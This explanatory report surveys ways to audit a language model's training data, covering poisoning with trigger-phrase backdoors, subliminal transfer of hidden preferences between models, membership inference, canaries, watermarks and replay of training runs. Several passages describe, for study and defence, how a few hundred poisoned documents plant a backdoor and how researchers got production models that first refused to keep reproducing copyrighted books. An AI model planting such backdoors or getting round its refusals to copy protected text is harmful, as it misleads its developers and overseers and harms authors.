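Some datasets are only lists of links, and each developer who uses one downloads the linked content separately. A hash of such a dataset commits its maker only to the links, because the content behind them can change without affecting the hash.

In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued that attackers could exploit this to *poison* training data by planting material that makes a model misbehave. They studied web addresses that had come up for sale after a dataset listed them, and widely used sources that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. They estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. Dataset makers can reduce the risk from resold addresses by recording each item's hash when they list it, so that users can discard whatever has changed. Users will also lose some good data, because resizing an image changes its hash.

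Many researchers then assumed that an attacker needed to control some percentage of the training data, which would have made large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, giving the larger models proportionally more clean text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

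The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter models. In separate fine-tuning experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

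Behaviours more complicated than producing gibberish may need more documents. Souly and colleagues chose this simple behaviour partly because they could measure it without further training. The largest model they tested was also small compared with today's leading systems. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. The team did not test whether backdoors planted in this way survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

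Graf and colleagues offer some evidence on that last question, for a different kind of poison. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion weights on text that favoured one company over a competitor. After instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the bias and the larger ones kept under 15%. They also estimated that an outsider's comment could reach the final training corpus through about 0.13% of crawled pages. For comparison, Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The team based this estimate on simulated comments and did not post any on real websites.

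A signed manifest would list poisoned documents correctly along with all the others, and a random sample of 300 files would almost never include one. Once someone discovers that a source was poisoned, the developer can look up in the record which of its models used that source.

### Contents the makers did not know about

LAION-5B is a list of links to billions of images with their captions, released in 2022 by the German nonprofit LAION. Developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset contained links to child sexual abuse material. LAION had run automated filters over the data and had not set out to collect such images, so at release it could have honestly signed a manifest that did not mention them.

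The researchers found the material partly by comparing images with fingerprints of known abuse images. These fingerprints still match after small changes such as resizing, whereas the hashes in a manifest would not. Even so, this method finds only images that someone has already catalogued. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in 2024, but this did not affect the copies that developers had already downloaded or the models they had trained.

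Outsiders could do this search because LAION had published its list. If a company had kept a similar dataset private, probably nobody outside would have found the images. A lack of reported problems is therefore no reason for a buyer to prefer a secret dataset. The agency could ask the dataset's maker to run a similar search for pirated books, comparing the dataset with a catalogue of known titles by a method that still finds matches when the formatting or a few words have changed.

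### Data written by another model

A person can read an entire dataset, find nothing wrong, and still miss something that affects the model trained on it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's.

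In the original experiments, this required the teacher and student to start from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for why a shared starting point would help. The student's weights initially match the teacher's one for one, so a change that makes the student better at copying the teacher's numbers also tends to bring it closer to the teacher in other ways.

For much of 2026, researchers debated how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the effect was meaningful in only one of four models tested and failed for more complex ideas such as "AI is superior to humans". In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. They found that the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights,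 and that it depended on the instructions given to the model. In one test, a student model named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers with the instructions it had seen in training and in 12.9% without them. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, 2026) dispute the explanation. They adjusted the size of the training steps separately for each version of LoRA and trained students on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher. A student with the smallest LoRA add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights fine-tuned. The 3% result agrees with what Nief and colleagues found for full fine-tuning at this scale. But transfer grew as the student saw more distinct examples, and with far more data, full fine-tuning passed on the preference too. LoRA therefore makes the effect much stronger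 but isn't necessary for it.

The requirement for a shared base model has also weakened. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared pairs of small models with different starting weights, training data and designs. They counted a transfer when a student's preference for the animal was stronger than every control student's, and measured how much the probability of naming it increased.

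| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Pythia and OLMo, two different designs | 14% | 2.5 percentage points |

Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random, keeping only how often the teacher had used each number. In the Pythia models, 40–92% of the effect remained, compared with 5–36% in the OLMo models. Some of the preference for cats was therefore transmitted through how often the teacher used each number, a pattern no reader would connect with cats.

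Ordinary text can have a similar effect. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, a teacher model with a hidden preference answered everyday questions, and an AI judge that knew the preference removed suspicious answers. Student models trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preference, even across different base models. Later researchers found that readers could often spot subtle traces of it in the remaining text, so the cause may be imperfect filtering more than a hidden signal. In either case, the developer would have believed that its data was clean.

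These experiments mostly involve favourite animals, and they don't show that commercial models have acquired anything harmful in this way. But the conditions for it are common enough. The effect is strongest when both models start from the same base, which may well be the case when a company uses one of its own models to write training data for another.

For data written by AI, then, the manifest should name the model that wrote it, its version and base model, and the instructions it was given, as well as providing a hash and a sample of the text. A phrase like OpenAI's "third-party models" would be too vague. If the agency's maker used synthetic letters as examples, the agency should ask which model wrote them, even if every letter looks harmless.

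## Testing a finished model for its data and its parent model

An outsider without the training data or any record of the training can still test the model itself. Some tests look for traces of a particular text, and others for traces of an older model the developer may have started from. A novelist, a rival laboratory or the agency can run many of these tests without the developer's permission. How much a positive result proves depends mostly on whether the tester can work out the test's false alarm rate.

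### Membership inference

Training makes a model better at predicting the texts in its training data. *Membership inference* uses this effect to test whether a given text was among them. The simplest version has three steps:

1. The tester runs the text through the model and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next.
2. She averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities. For a model $f$ and a text $x$ of $n$ tokens, this gives the *loss*, $\ell(f,x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_f(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$. A low loss means that the model predicted the text well.
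3. If the loss is below a chosen threshold, she concludes that the text was in the training data.

A nursery rhyme or a standard contract clause will have a low loss in almost any model. Stronger versions of the test therefore use *reference models*. The tester trains some models with the text and some without it, then checks which group's losses are closer to the suspect model's. This takes a lot of compute, because she has to train many models to test one.

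Even when a test's error rates are known, most of its positive results can be wrong if the developer used few of the works tested. Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 books, and the developer used 100 of them. The test flags 10% of the used books and 1% of the unused ones (its *false positive rate*). It will flag 10 of the 100 used books and 99 of the 9,900 others, so only 10 of the 109 flagged books, about 9%, were in the training data. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10, so it raises the odds that a book was used only from 1:99 to 10:99.

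Researchers have had trouble building accurate tests for language models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) describe tests that use less computation by omitting reference models as brittle, and their success as nearly arbitrary. They ran one of the strongest known tests on models with 10 million to 1 billion weights, training the reference models on over 20 billion tokens of web text. The test could beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. The AUC is the probability that the test scores a randomly chosen training text higher than a randomly chosen other text, so guessing would give 0.5.

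Hayes and colleagues could check every answer because they had trained the models themselves, but someone testing a commercial model can't. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can know the false positive rate of such a test. This rate is the probability that the test would flag the text if the developer had trained the same model without it. Measuring it would require retraining the model many times without the text, which would take the developer's data and code and a great deal of money.

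Testers have tried several substitutes. Many ran the test on texts published after the model's training ended, which can't have been in the training data, and counted the false alarms. But newer texts differ from older ones in other ways. One comparison used Wikipedia-style texts from before 2017 and texts from after the start of 2023, such as a report of a referendum on 6 February 2023. A reader can tell these apart by the dates in them, without using the model. An earlier study by three of the same authors found that such "blind" methods beat the published membership tests on those tests' own benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues add that current tests largely stop working once researchers remove these differences.

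A tester could instead compare texts from just before and just after the training cut-off, which look much more alike. Researchers did this for OpenLLaMA, an open model with a cut-off in February 2023, using scientific papers from the months on either side. However, the developer may have collected its scientific papers long before the cut-off, in which case neither group was in the training data. A novelist also couldn't use this method to check for a book published ten years before the cut-off.

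Another proposed test checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a published text than to its unpublished drafts, but it can give false positives. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could have called him Leo Osborne, and that a developer trains a model on the web after removing every excerpt from the books. The model would still assign a far higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles use the name so often. The test would wrongly indicate that the developer had used the novel.

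This argument is convincing about courtroom proof, but membership inference can still be useful in research, where the tester controls the training, and as an easy way to choose which texts to test more rigorously. Zhang and colleagues instead recommend random canaries, watermarked data and the extraction of long passages. A tester can calculate the false positive rates of these methods, or at least argue that they are tiny.

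### Canaries and watermarks

A *canary* is a random string planted in a text so that someone can later test whether a model was trained on it. Suppose a newspaper generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random, and hides it in the code of an article's web page, where a crawler will collect it but readers won't see it. The newspaper keeps the other 999 secret. When a new model comes out, the newspaper ranks all 1,000 strings by the model's loss on them.

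If the developer never trained on the published string, nothing distinguishes it from the others, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first, and ranking first gives $p = 1/1{,}000$. More generally, an unused string has at most a $k/N$ chance of ranking among the first $k$ of $N$. The newspaper doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the training data, because it created the randomness itself.

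The newspaper could cheat by choosing its "published" string after seeing the ranking. To rule this out, it can mark the chosen string in the full list and publish a hash of that marked list before the test. It also has to count all its attempts, because if it tests 50 unrelated models that never saw the string, there is about a 5% chance that the string will rank first for at least one of them.

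A $p$ of 1/1,000 is also not the probability that the developer is innocent. If training on the page would put the string first half the time, the likelihood ratio is 500. If the odds that the developer used the page were 1 to 99 before the test, a first place raises them to about 5 to 1.

The result also doesn't show how the text reached the developer. Another site may have copied the whole page, including the hidden code, and the developer may have crawled the copy or bought a dataset that contained it. The newspaper could narrow this down by planting different strings on its own site and in the feed it sells to customers. It would still have to prove separately that the developer lacked permission. Canaries also work only for text that the owner publishes after planting them, so they don't help with the novels already in Books3.

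A *data watermark* spreads the random signal through the wording. The owner uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then has a language model write or rephrase the text with a slight preference for green ones. A model trained on enough of this text will pick up some of the preference. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a passage contained 28 green tokens where a human writer would have used about 9. They put the probability of this happening by chance at about $7 \times 10^{-14}$.

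"Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive" reports that testers can detect a watermark in a model with high confidence when as little as 5% of the training text carries it. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, that would be 500 billion tokens, far more than a novelist could write. She would also have to let software reword her book to add the watermark. Watermarks suit a company that sells AI-written text, because a rival could easily build a small fine-tuning dataset in which at least 5% of the text came from that company's model.

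### Getting whole passages out of a model

If a model outputs a long, little-known passage, this *extraction* is strong evidence that it was trained on that passage. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the false positive rate is at most about $|\mathcal{P}|/|\mathcal{U}|$, where $|\mathcal{P}|$ is the number of prompts the tester tries and $|\mathcal{U}|$ is the number of about equally plausible continuations of a typical prompt. Nobody can count the plausible continuations exactly, but "1 2 3 4" clearly has very few and the opening of a news story has a vast number. A tester should therefore choose distinctive passages and avoid prompts that give away the answer. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

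Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books from Books3 on 14 models with downloadable weights. They took a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book, gave the model the first 50 tokens, and multiplied the probabilities it assigned to each of the next 50. The product is the probability that the model would produce those 50 tokens exactly, so they didn't have to generate any text. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%. That threshold is strict for 50 tokens, since even a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would produce the passage only about 0.5% of the time.

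Most models had memorised little of most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Passages that the model would reproduce with a probability of at least 1% covered 90.89% of the Harry Potter book, and those with a probability of at least 50% covered 43.26%. Cooper and colleagues got the model to produce a near-perfect copy of the whole book from only the first few words of the first chapter. The same model's extraction rate across random passages from Books3 was only about 0.6%, so a developer can quote a low average for a model that has memorised almost all of some novels.

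They also checked for false alarms. They extracted nothing from a novel published after Llama's training except the copyright notice and well-known quotations. Among some 62,000 passages, the most probable was 13 orders of magnitude below their threshold. They then tested Phi-4, which Microsoft had not trained on whole copyrighted books. The only parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* that Phi-4 reproduced were famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a Barack Obama speech. Those passages were in Phi-4's training data in some form, but they could have come from thousands of web pages, so reproducing them does not prove that Microsoft used the book.

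Companies that offer models only through a web service add refusals and filters to stop such copying. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of these services in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening sentence or two of a book, asked the model to continue it, and then kept asking for more without supplying any further text from the book. Two of the models complied at once, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 at first refused. The researchers counted only near-exact blocks of at least 100 words. Their best runs on the first Harry Potter book gave these results:

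| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest block | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 119.97 dollars |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 2.44 dollars |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 8.16 dollars |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 1.37 dollars |

These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each one and reported the run that recovered the most. They recovered 10% or less in most of their experiments. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter, which may reflect its safeguards more than what it had memorised. All four models are now old, and newer ones may be harder to copy from.

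### A dispute over what counts

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reported even more copying. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. They then gave the models summaries of excerpts from 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data, and generated 100 answers for each excerpt. They reported that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, including single passages of more than 460 words.

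Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the headline percentages are invalid. Cooper, who worked on both of the extraction studies above, wrote the critique after people considering lawsuits asked about the paper. That paper's main measure counts any match of five words in a row, far below the usual 37. A phrase like "two cups on the table" could turn up in any competent story. For a book with 300 excerpts, the method compares the book with 30,000 generated texts, which together are roughly 100 times its length, so some short matches are inevitable. The summaries are about half as long as the excerpts and follow them sentence by sentence, so they may lead the model to the author's words. Cooper also objects that the paper has no negative controls, meaning runs on books the model can't have memorised.

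Liu and colleagues describe two controls that score the test books against unrelated books and against the texts generated for those books, and they report that chance matches fall well below their results. These controls measure how common the phrases are, but not how much a summary of the right book helps. Measuring that would require a book published after the models were trained. The ordinary GPT-4o, which had the same summaries but no fine-tuning, reached an average coverage of only 7.36%, so the summaries alone don't fully explain the results.

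When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on one author and tested them on others, matches covered an average of 48.54% of the words in a book. But 76.6% of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in matches of 50 words or more. Counting only these long matches as extraction, the models extracted around 3% of the words in an average book. The share was much higher for a few books. For example, long matches in GPT-4o's output covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*. A plaintiff could reasonably rely on the long matches, but not on the claim that the models can reproduce most of a typical book.

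Liu and colleagues also searched two large web collections for the source of the extracted passages, but 90% of those longer than 150 words were in neither. However, 80 of the 81 books were in Books3 or the pirate library LibGen. This suggests that the developers trained on complete copies, but it doesn't identify the files they used, which could have been scans of purchased copies, for instance. In several lawsuits, plaintiffs learned more about the files from court discovery than from any test on a model. A developer could dispute a positive test by forging a training transcript that leaves the book out.

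### Finding a parent model

The maker of the agency's model claims to have used only the declared corpus. That claim also covers any older model the maker started from, so the agency may want to test its model against suspected parent models.

If the agency has the weights of both models, it can compare them directly. Separate training runs produce very different weights, whereas fine-tuning usually changes them only a little. One simple measure is the cosine between the two models' lists of weights, $w$ and $v$, which is $\frac{w \cdot v}{\lVert w \rVert \lVert v \rVert}$. For two unrelated random lists of a million numbers, this is typically around 0.001. For a model and a light fine-tune of it, it is close to 1. A copier can hide the resemblance by reordering the units inside a layer, which scrambles the list without changing the model's behaviour. A careful tester therefore matches up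 the units first. Similar weights don't show which model came first.

Without the weights, the agency could ask both models the same questions and compare their answers. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* reports that this can fail badly, because models trained independently on similar data may behave more alike than a parent and its descendant. A developer can make its model easier to recognise by training it to give a secret reply to a secret phrase, but must do this before releasing the model.

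Rohith Kuditipudi and colleagues, who wrote that paper, found a signal that developers leave without trying. A palimpsest is a parchment on which older writing remains faintly visible under the new. Language models tend to remember recent training texts better than earlier ones, and a descendant inherits this pattern. The test works as follows:

1. The developer of the suspected parent takes a random sample of its training texts, with each text's position in the training order.
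2. It measures the log-probability that the suspect model gives to each text and subtracts the log-probability from an unrelated reference model. This removes much of the difference between easy and hard texts.
3. It calculates the rank correlation between these values and the positions.

Developers normally shuffle their data before training. A model with no connection to that training run can't reflect the random order, so any correlation with it must be chance, and the tester can calculate exactly how likely a correlation that strong is. If she accepts only results with $p$ below 1/1,000, an unrelated model has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering a false alarm. This limit holds whatever the training data contains, a guarantee that ordinary membership inference lacks.

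The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. With a correlation of 0.01, a sample of 10,000 texts gives a result about one standard deviation from zero, which could easily be chance, while a sample of a million gives about ten. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo, with 1 to 12 billion weights, and obtained a $p$ of about $10^{-8}$ or less in all but six cases. Several of the weakest results came from small models that fine-tuning had badly damaged. A copier can therefore escape detection, but perhaps only by making the model much worse.

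Further training weakens the signal but does not necessarily remove it. After one OLMo model made the pass over the data that researchers tested for, it trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens. The test still gave a $p$ below $10^{-4}$, but it needed 256 million tokens of queries. If a web service returns text without probabilities, the tester can estimate them from its answers.

The test also found an apparent error in the documentation of Pythia-2.8b-deduped, a widely used model. According to the documentation, the model was trained on a version of the Pile dataset with duplicates removed, but its memory of the training order matched the version with duplicates ($p = 10^{-60}$). Researchers had used this model to study how training works, apparently without anyone noticing the discrepancy.

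Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried to identify a model's parent from text alone, such as social media posts. One method needs several hundred thousand tokens to give consistent results. Another can work with a few hundred, but the tester has to retrain the last part of the parent model several times on reshuffled data. In experiments with very small models, the second method stopped working once the copier had fine-tuned on a number of documents equal to about 1% of the parent's original training set.

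The agency can't run the order test without the parent's training order, which few companies publish. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of a harmless part of the training data, such as its Wikipedia articles. If the order is already public, a positive result may not mean that the model came from the suspected parent, because a new model trained from scratch on the same files in the same order would show the same correlation. A negative result for one suspected parent doesn't rule out any other.

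### Accusations of distillation

*Distillation* means training one model on another model's outputs. The new model learns from the other's text without inheriting its weights, so the cosine similarity between the two models' weights would not reveal distillation. The published experiments with training order also mostly concern models that inherited weights. A laboratory that suspects a rival of distilling its model therefore has few good tests.

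In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, but gave no details. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said it had linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses and other technical records. Neither statement included a test of an accused company's model that outsiders could repeat.

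Account records may be good evidence that someone collected a model's outputs, although outsiders have to trust the accuser's reading of them. They don't show what the collector did with the outputs. Companies also query rival models to compare them with their own, but 16 million exchanges would be a lot for that purpose.

DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. That denial could be true even if OpenAI is right that someone at DeepSeek collected its models' outputs. The public evidence doesn't settle the matter.

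A laboratory could get better evidence by planting canaries, or unusual strings, in its answers to suspicious accounts. If a rival's model later ranked one of these strings as the most likely of 1,000, the rival could hardly claim that it came from the open web, unless someone had posted the answer there. The rival could remove the canaries by filtering out odd strings, so a watermark in the wording might work better. The accuser would need to commit to its strings or watermark key in advance. To test for canaries, it would also need the rival model's probabilities for them, which anyone can compute if the model has open weights, as R1 does.

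### When the tests find nothing

The agency's maker wants credit for not using certain data, but the tests provide little evidence of that. The membership test in the publisher's example misses 90% of the books that the developer used and correctly gives a negative result for 99% of the others. A negative result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 90/99, or about 0.91. If the agency thought there was a 20% chance that the maker had used a certain book, a negative result would lower this to about 18.5%.

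Extraction is much better at proving use, but it has the same weakness in that a failed test doesn't show that a book wasn't used. Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B on Books3, which includes *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. Yet Cooper and colleagues could extract less than 0.4% of the novel from the model. When Ahmed and colleagues tested commercial services, they failed to extract anything from a novel published after the models' training. They also extracted nothing from *The Duchess War*, a romance novel that had been circulating in Books3 for years. Their test therefore couldn't distinguish a book that could not have been in the training data from one that may well have been.

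Little-known novels give the best evidence of where a text came from, but models rarely memorise them. Small models may not memorise famous books either. Pythia 12B was trained on Books3, but the passages it would reproduce with a probability of at least 1% covered just 0.40% of *Harry Potter*. Adobe's SlimLM is small too, so an author who extracted none of her book from it would have learned almost nothing about whether the book was in SlimPajama.

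## Replaying parts of a training run

If testing a finished model reveals little, a verifier may learn much more from its training transcript, because training is a calculation that someone else can repeat. The verifier loads one checkpoint, trains it on the texts that the developer lists as coming next, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the two differ by more than hardware noise can explain, the transcript is wrong somewhere.

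### From ownership to training data

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced this kind of replay for two other purposes. It was meant to let a company prove that it had trained a model that someone else had copied, and to let a company check parts of its training that it had outsourced to other people's computers.

Under Jia and colleagues' scheme, the model's owner keeps a log of regular checkpoints, the settings, the contents of each batch and signatures of the data. A verifier replays selected stretches of training and accepts them if the resulting weights are close enough to those in the log. The tolerance has to be larger than the variation from hardware noise but much smaller than the distance between two independent training runs. To save computation, the verifier replays only the stretches where the weights changed most, because Jia and colleagues expected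 to find the flaws in a faked log there.

They argued that a thief who had the finished weights and the training data would need at least as much computing to fake a log as to train the model. This would be good enough for a dispute about ownership, since a thief who has to do that much computing gains little by stealing. But it wouldn't be good enough for the agency, because a developer that had trained on pirated books might willingly do that much computing again to hide them.

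Choi and colleagues therefore set a harder problem, proof-of-training-data, in which the verifier has to catch any forger whose calculations are feasible at all, however much the forger spends. With $U$ again standing for the data used and $D$ for the data declared, a valid method has to satisfy two conditions:

- If $D = U$, the verifier accepts the transcript with probability at least $1-\delta_1$.
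- If $D \neq U$, the verifier rejects it with probability at least $1-\delta_2$.

Both $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ must be much smaller than one half. The method also needs two properties, which Choi and colleagues call uniqueness and faithfulness. *Uniqueness* means that the developer can't find a second dataset that would honestly have led to the same weights. Without some restriction on how training starts, a developer could easily violate this by claiming that its "random" starting weights happened to be the finished model. *Faithfulness* means that the verifier can detect checkpoints that could not have come from training on the declared data.

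No existing method, including theirs, fully meets this definition. They describe their method as a set of heuristics and an opening proposal. They accept that a verifier who does much less computing than the developer will almost certainly miss a change to a few texts. They designed their checks to catch developers who misreport a substantial part of the data.

### How the verifier checks a transcript

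The protection starts before training. A training program makes its random choices from a starting number called a *seed*, and Choi and colleagues require the developer to calculate this seed from the data:

$$s = H\big(H(x_1)\,\Vert\,H(x_2)\,\Vert\cdots\Vert\,H(x_a)\,\Vert\,r\big)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, $x_1$ to $x_a$ are the texts, and $r$ is a 32-bit number that the developer picks, which lets it run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines the starting weights and the order in which the program reads the texts. If the developer later changes one letter of one text, the seed changes, and the new order is unrelated to the old one. To replace a stolen book after training, a developer would need a substitute dataset whose order happened to fit the old checkpoints.

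The seed also stops a developer from writing a text to push the weights in a chosen direction at a chosen point in training, because the developer has to fix all the texts before knowing when each one will be used or what the weights will be by then.

Once training is over, the verifier recalculates the seed using only the hashes of the texts. It then measures how far the weights moved in each *segment*, the stretch of training between two checkpoints. At each checkpoint, it also measures the loss on *held-out* texts, which the developer takes from the end of the random order and never trains on. If either measure changes suddenly, the verifier flags that segment for closer examination.

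The main new check relies on an effect that Choi and colleagues believed nobody had documented before. For a short time, a model predicts the texts it has just trained on slightly better than similar texts it has not seen. They measure this by comparing the loss on a text $x$ with the average loss on the held-out texts $V$:

$$M(x,W_i) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\ell(W_i,v) - \ell(W_i,x)$$

Here $W_i$ stands for the weights at checkpoint $i$. As an invented example, suppose the average held-out loss falls from 3.30 to 3.29 over a segment, while the loss on one text in the segment falls from 3.32 to 3.19. The text's memorisation score $M$ then rises by 0.12, from −0.02 to 0.10. If the developer had not trained on that text in that segment, its score would probably have changed very little.

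One text is too little evidence, so the verifier samples perhaps 1% of each segment. To test the declared order, it counts how many of the sampled texts have a larger jump than the median text in the whole dataset. If the declared order were false, about half of them would, and the probability of getting 70 or more out of 100 by chance would be about 0.00004.

The same jumps can show whether the developer skipped some of the texts it declared. The verifier finds the range that contains the lowest tenth of jumps among the held-out texts and counts how many of the segment's texts fall in it. Suppose that only 1% would fall there if the developer had trained on the whole segment. If it secretly skipped half, the skipped texts would behave like held-out texts, and the share would be about $0.5 \times 1\% + 0.5 \times 10\% = 5.5\%$. Dividing this by 10% gives 0.55, an estimate of the largest fraction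 of the segment the developer could have skipped. Because this is an upper limit, a high value justifies retraining but doesn't prove that anything is missing.

Finally, the verifier retrains every suspicious segment and some random ones. The random ones are necessary because a developer who added undeclared data to every segment would raise all the weight changes together, so none would stand out. For each retrained segment, the verifier divides the distance between its own result and the declared checkpoint by the distance the weights moved during the segment. If the ratio exceeds the tolerance, the verifier retrains the segment again to rule out chance as the cause.

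### What the checks caught

Choi and colleagues tried this on the version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. They trained it for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which gave 18 segments. They then made several kinds of false transcript.

| False transcript | Checks that exposed it | Checks that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| The start of one run joined to the end of another, hiding the data that the final model trained on first | Weight changes; missing memory of earlier segments | None reported |
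| Invented checkpoints that smooth over such a join | Memorisation test | Loss on held-out texts |
| Undeclared data added to one segment | Weight changes; retraining | Memorisation test |
| Declared data left out of a segment | Memorisation test | None reported |

In the tests with added data, the researchers put undeclared material into the first, tenth or last segment, either 50% more web text or 5% computer code from GitHub. Retraining exposed both additions, but the memorisation test missed them because it covers only declared texts. In the tests with missing data, the check distinguished honest segments from those where the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the data.

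A developer can also skip some declared texts and train on the same amount of undeclared material instead. The number of texts in the segment then stays the same, and the weights may move about as far as expected. The memorisation test can still point to the missing texts, and retraining can confirm that something is wrong.

The memorisation effect also appeared in Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, whose makers publish the exact order of the training data. It was clearer in the larger models, which is encouraging for a verifier. It was weaker towards the end of training, when the program changes the weights by smaller amounts. At that stage, it was hard to see in the smallest model with a small sample, but still clear in the largest. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) caution in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that models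 may not always overfit in this way, and Choi and colleagues call their own evidence suggestive.

The new tests take about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. The verifier calculates four losses for every text it samples from a segment. Calculating a loss takes about a third as much computing as training on the text, so a 1% sample takes $4 \times 1\% \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.3\%$. Retraining three of the 18 segments would add another 17%.

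### How much to retrain

Whether three segments are enough depends on how widely the developer spread the undeclared data. Suppose that the developer tampered with $t$ of the 18 segments, that the verifier picks three at random, and that retraining a tampered segment always exposes it. The probability of catching the developer is

$$1-\binom{18-t}{3}\Big/\binom{18}{3}$$

If the developer tampered with nine segments, the probability of missing all of them is $\frac{9}{18}\times\frac{8}{17}\times\frac{7}{16}$, or about 10%, so the verifier has about a 90% chance of finding at least one. With two tampered segments the chance is 31%, and with one it is 17%. If there is only one tampered segment, the verifier would have to retrain 17 of the 18 segments, chosen at random, to have at least a 90% chance of finding it.

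A developer can't hide all its undeclared data in one segment, though, because a large addition makes the weights move further than usual in that segment. Choi and colleagues concede that their checks would miss a modest amount of undeclared data in a few segments.

A library of pirated books spread thinly through the training data presents a different problem. If the library is 30 billion tokens, which is a guess, it would make up 0.3% of a 10-trillion-token corpus. If the developer mixed it evenly into the whole run, any segment the verifier picked at random would contain some of it. But the verifier would have to notice an addition of 0.3%, and the smallest addition in the GPT-2 experiments was 5%. The effect of so small an addition could easily fall within the tolerance for hardware noise. Choi and colleagues say their method cannot yet detect copyright violations.

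Replay would still help the agency if the maker had declared a corpus without knowing that it contained the books, as the authors suing Adobe say happened with SlimPajama. An auditor could search the declared files for the books directly, and the replay would give some assurance that those were the files the maker had used.

### The dispute over forged transcripts

Researchers soon challenged the claim that faking a log takes as much work as training. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) reported faking logs that passed the checks with significantly less work. The team behind the original scheme, joined by Congyu Fang, responded in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. They found that the earlier attacks either couldn't be reproduced or worked only against a verifier with lenient settings. They also found new forgeries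 that took less work and succeeded across different settings.

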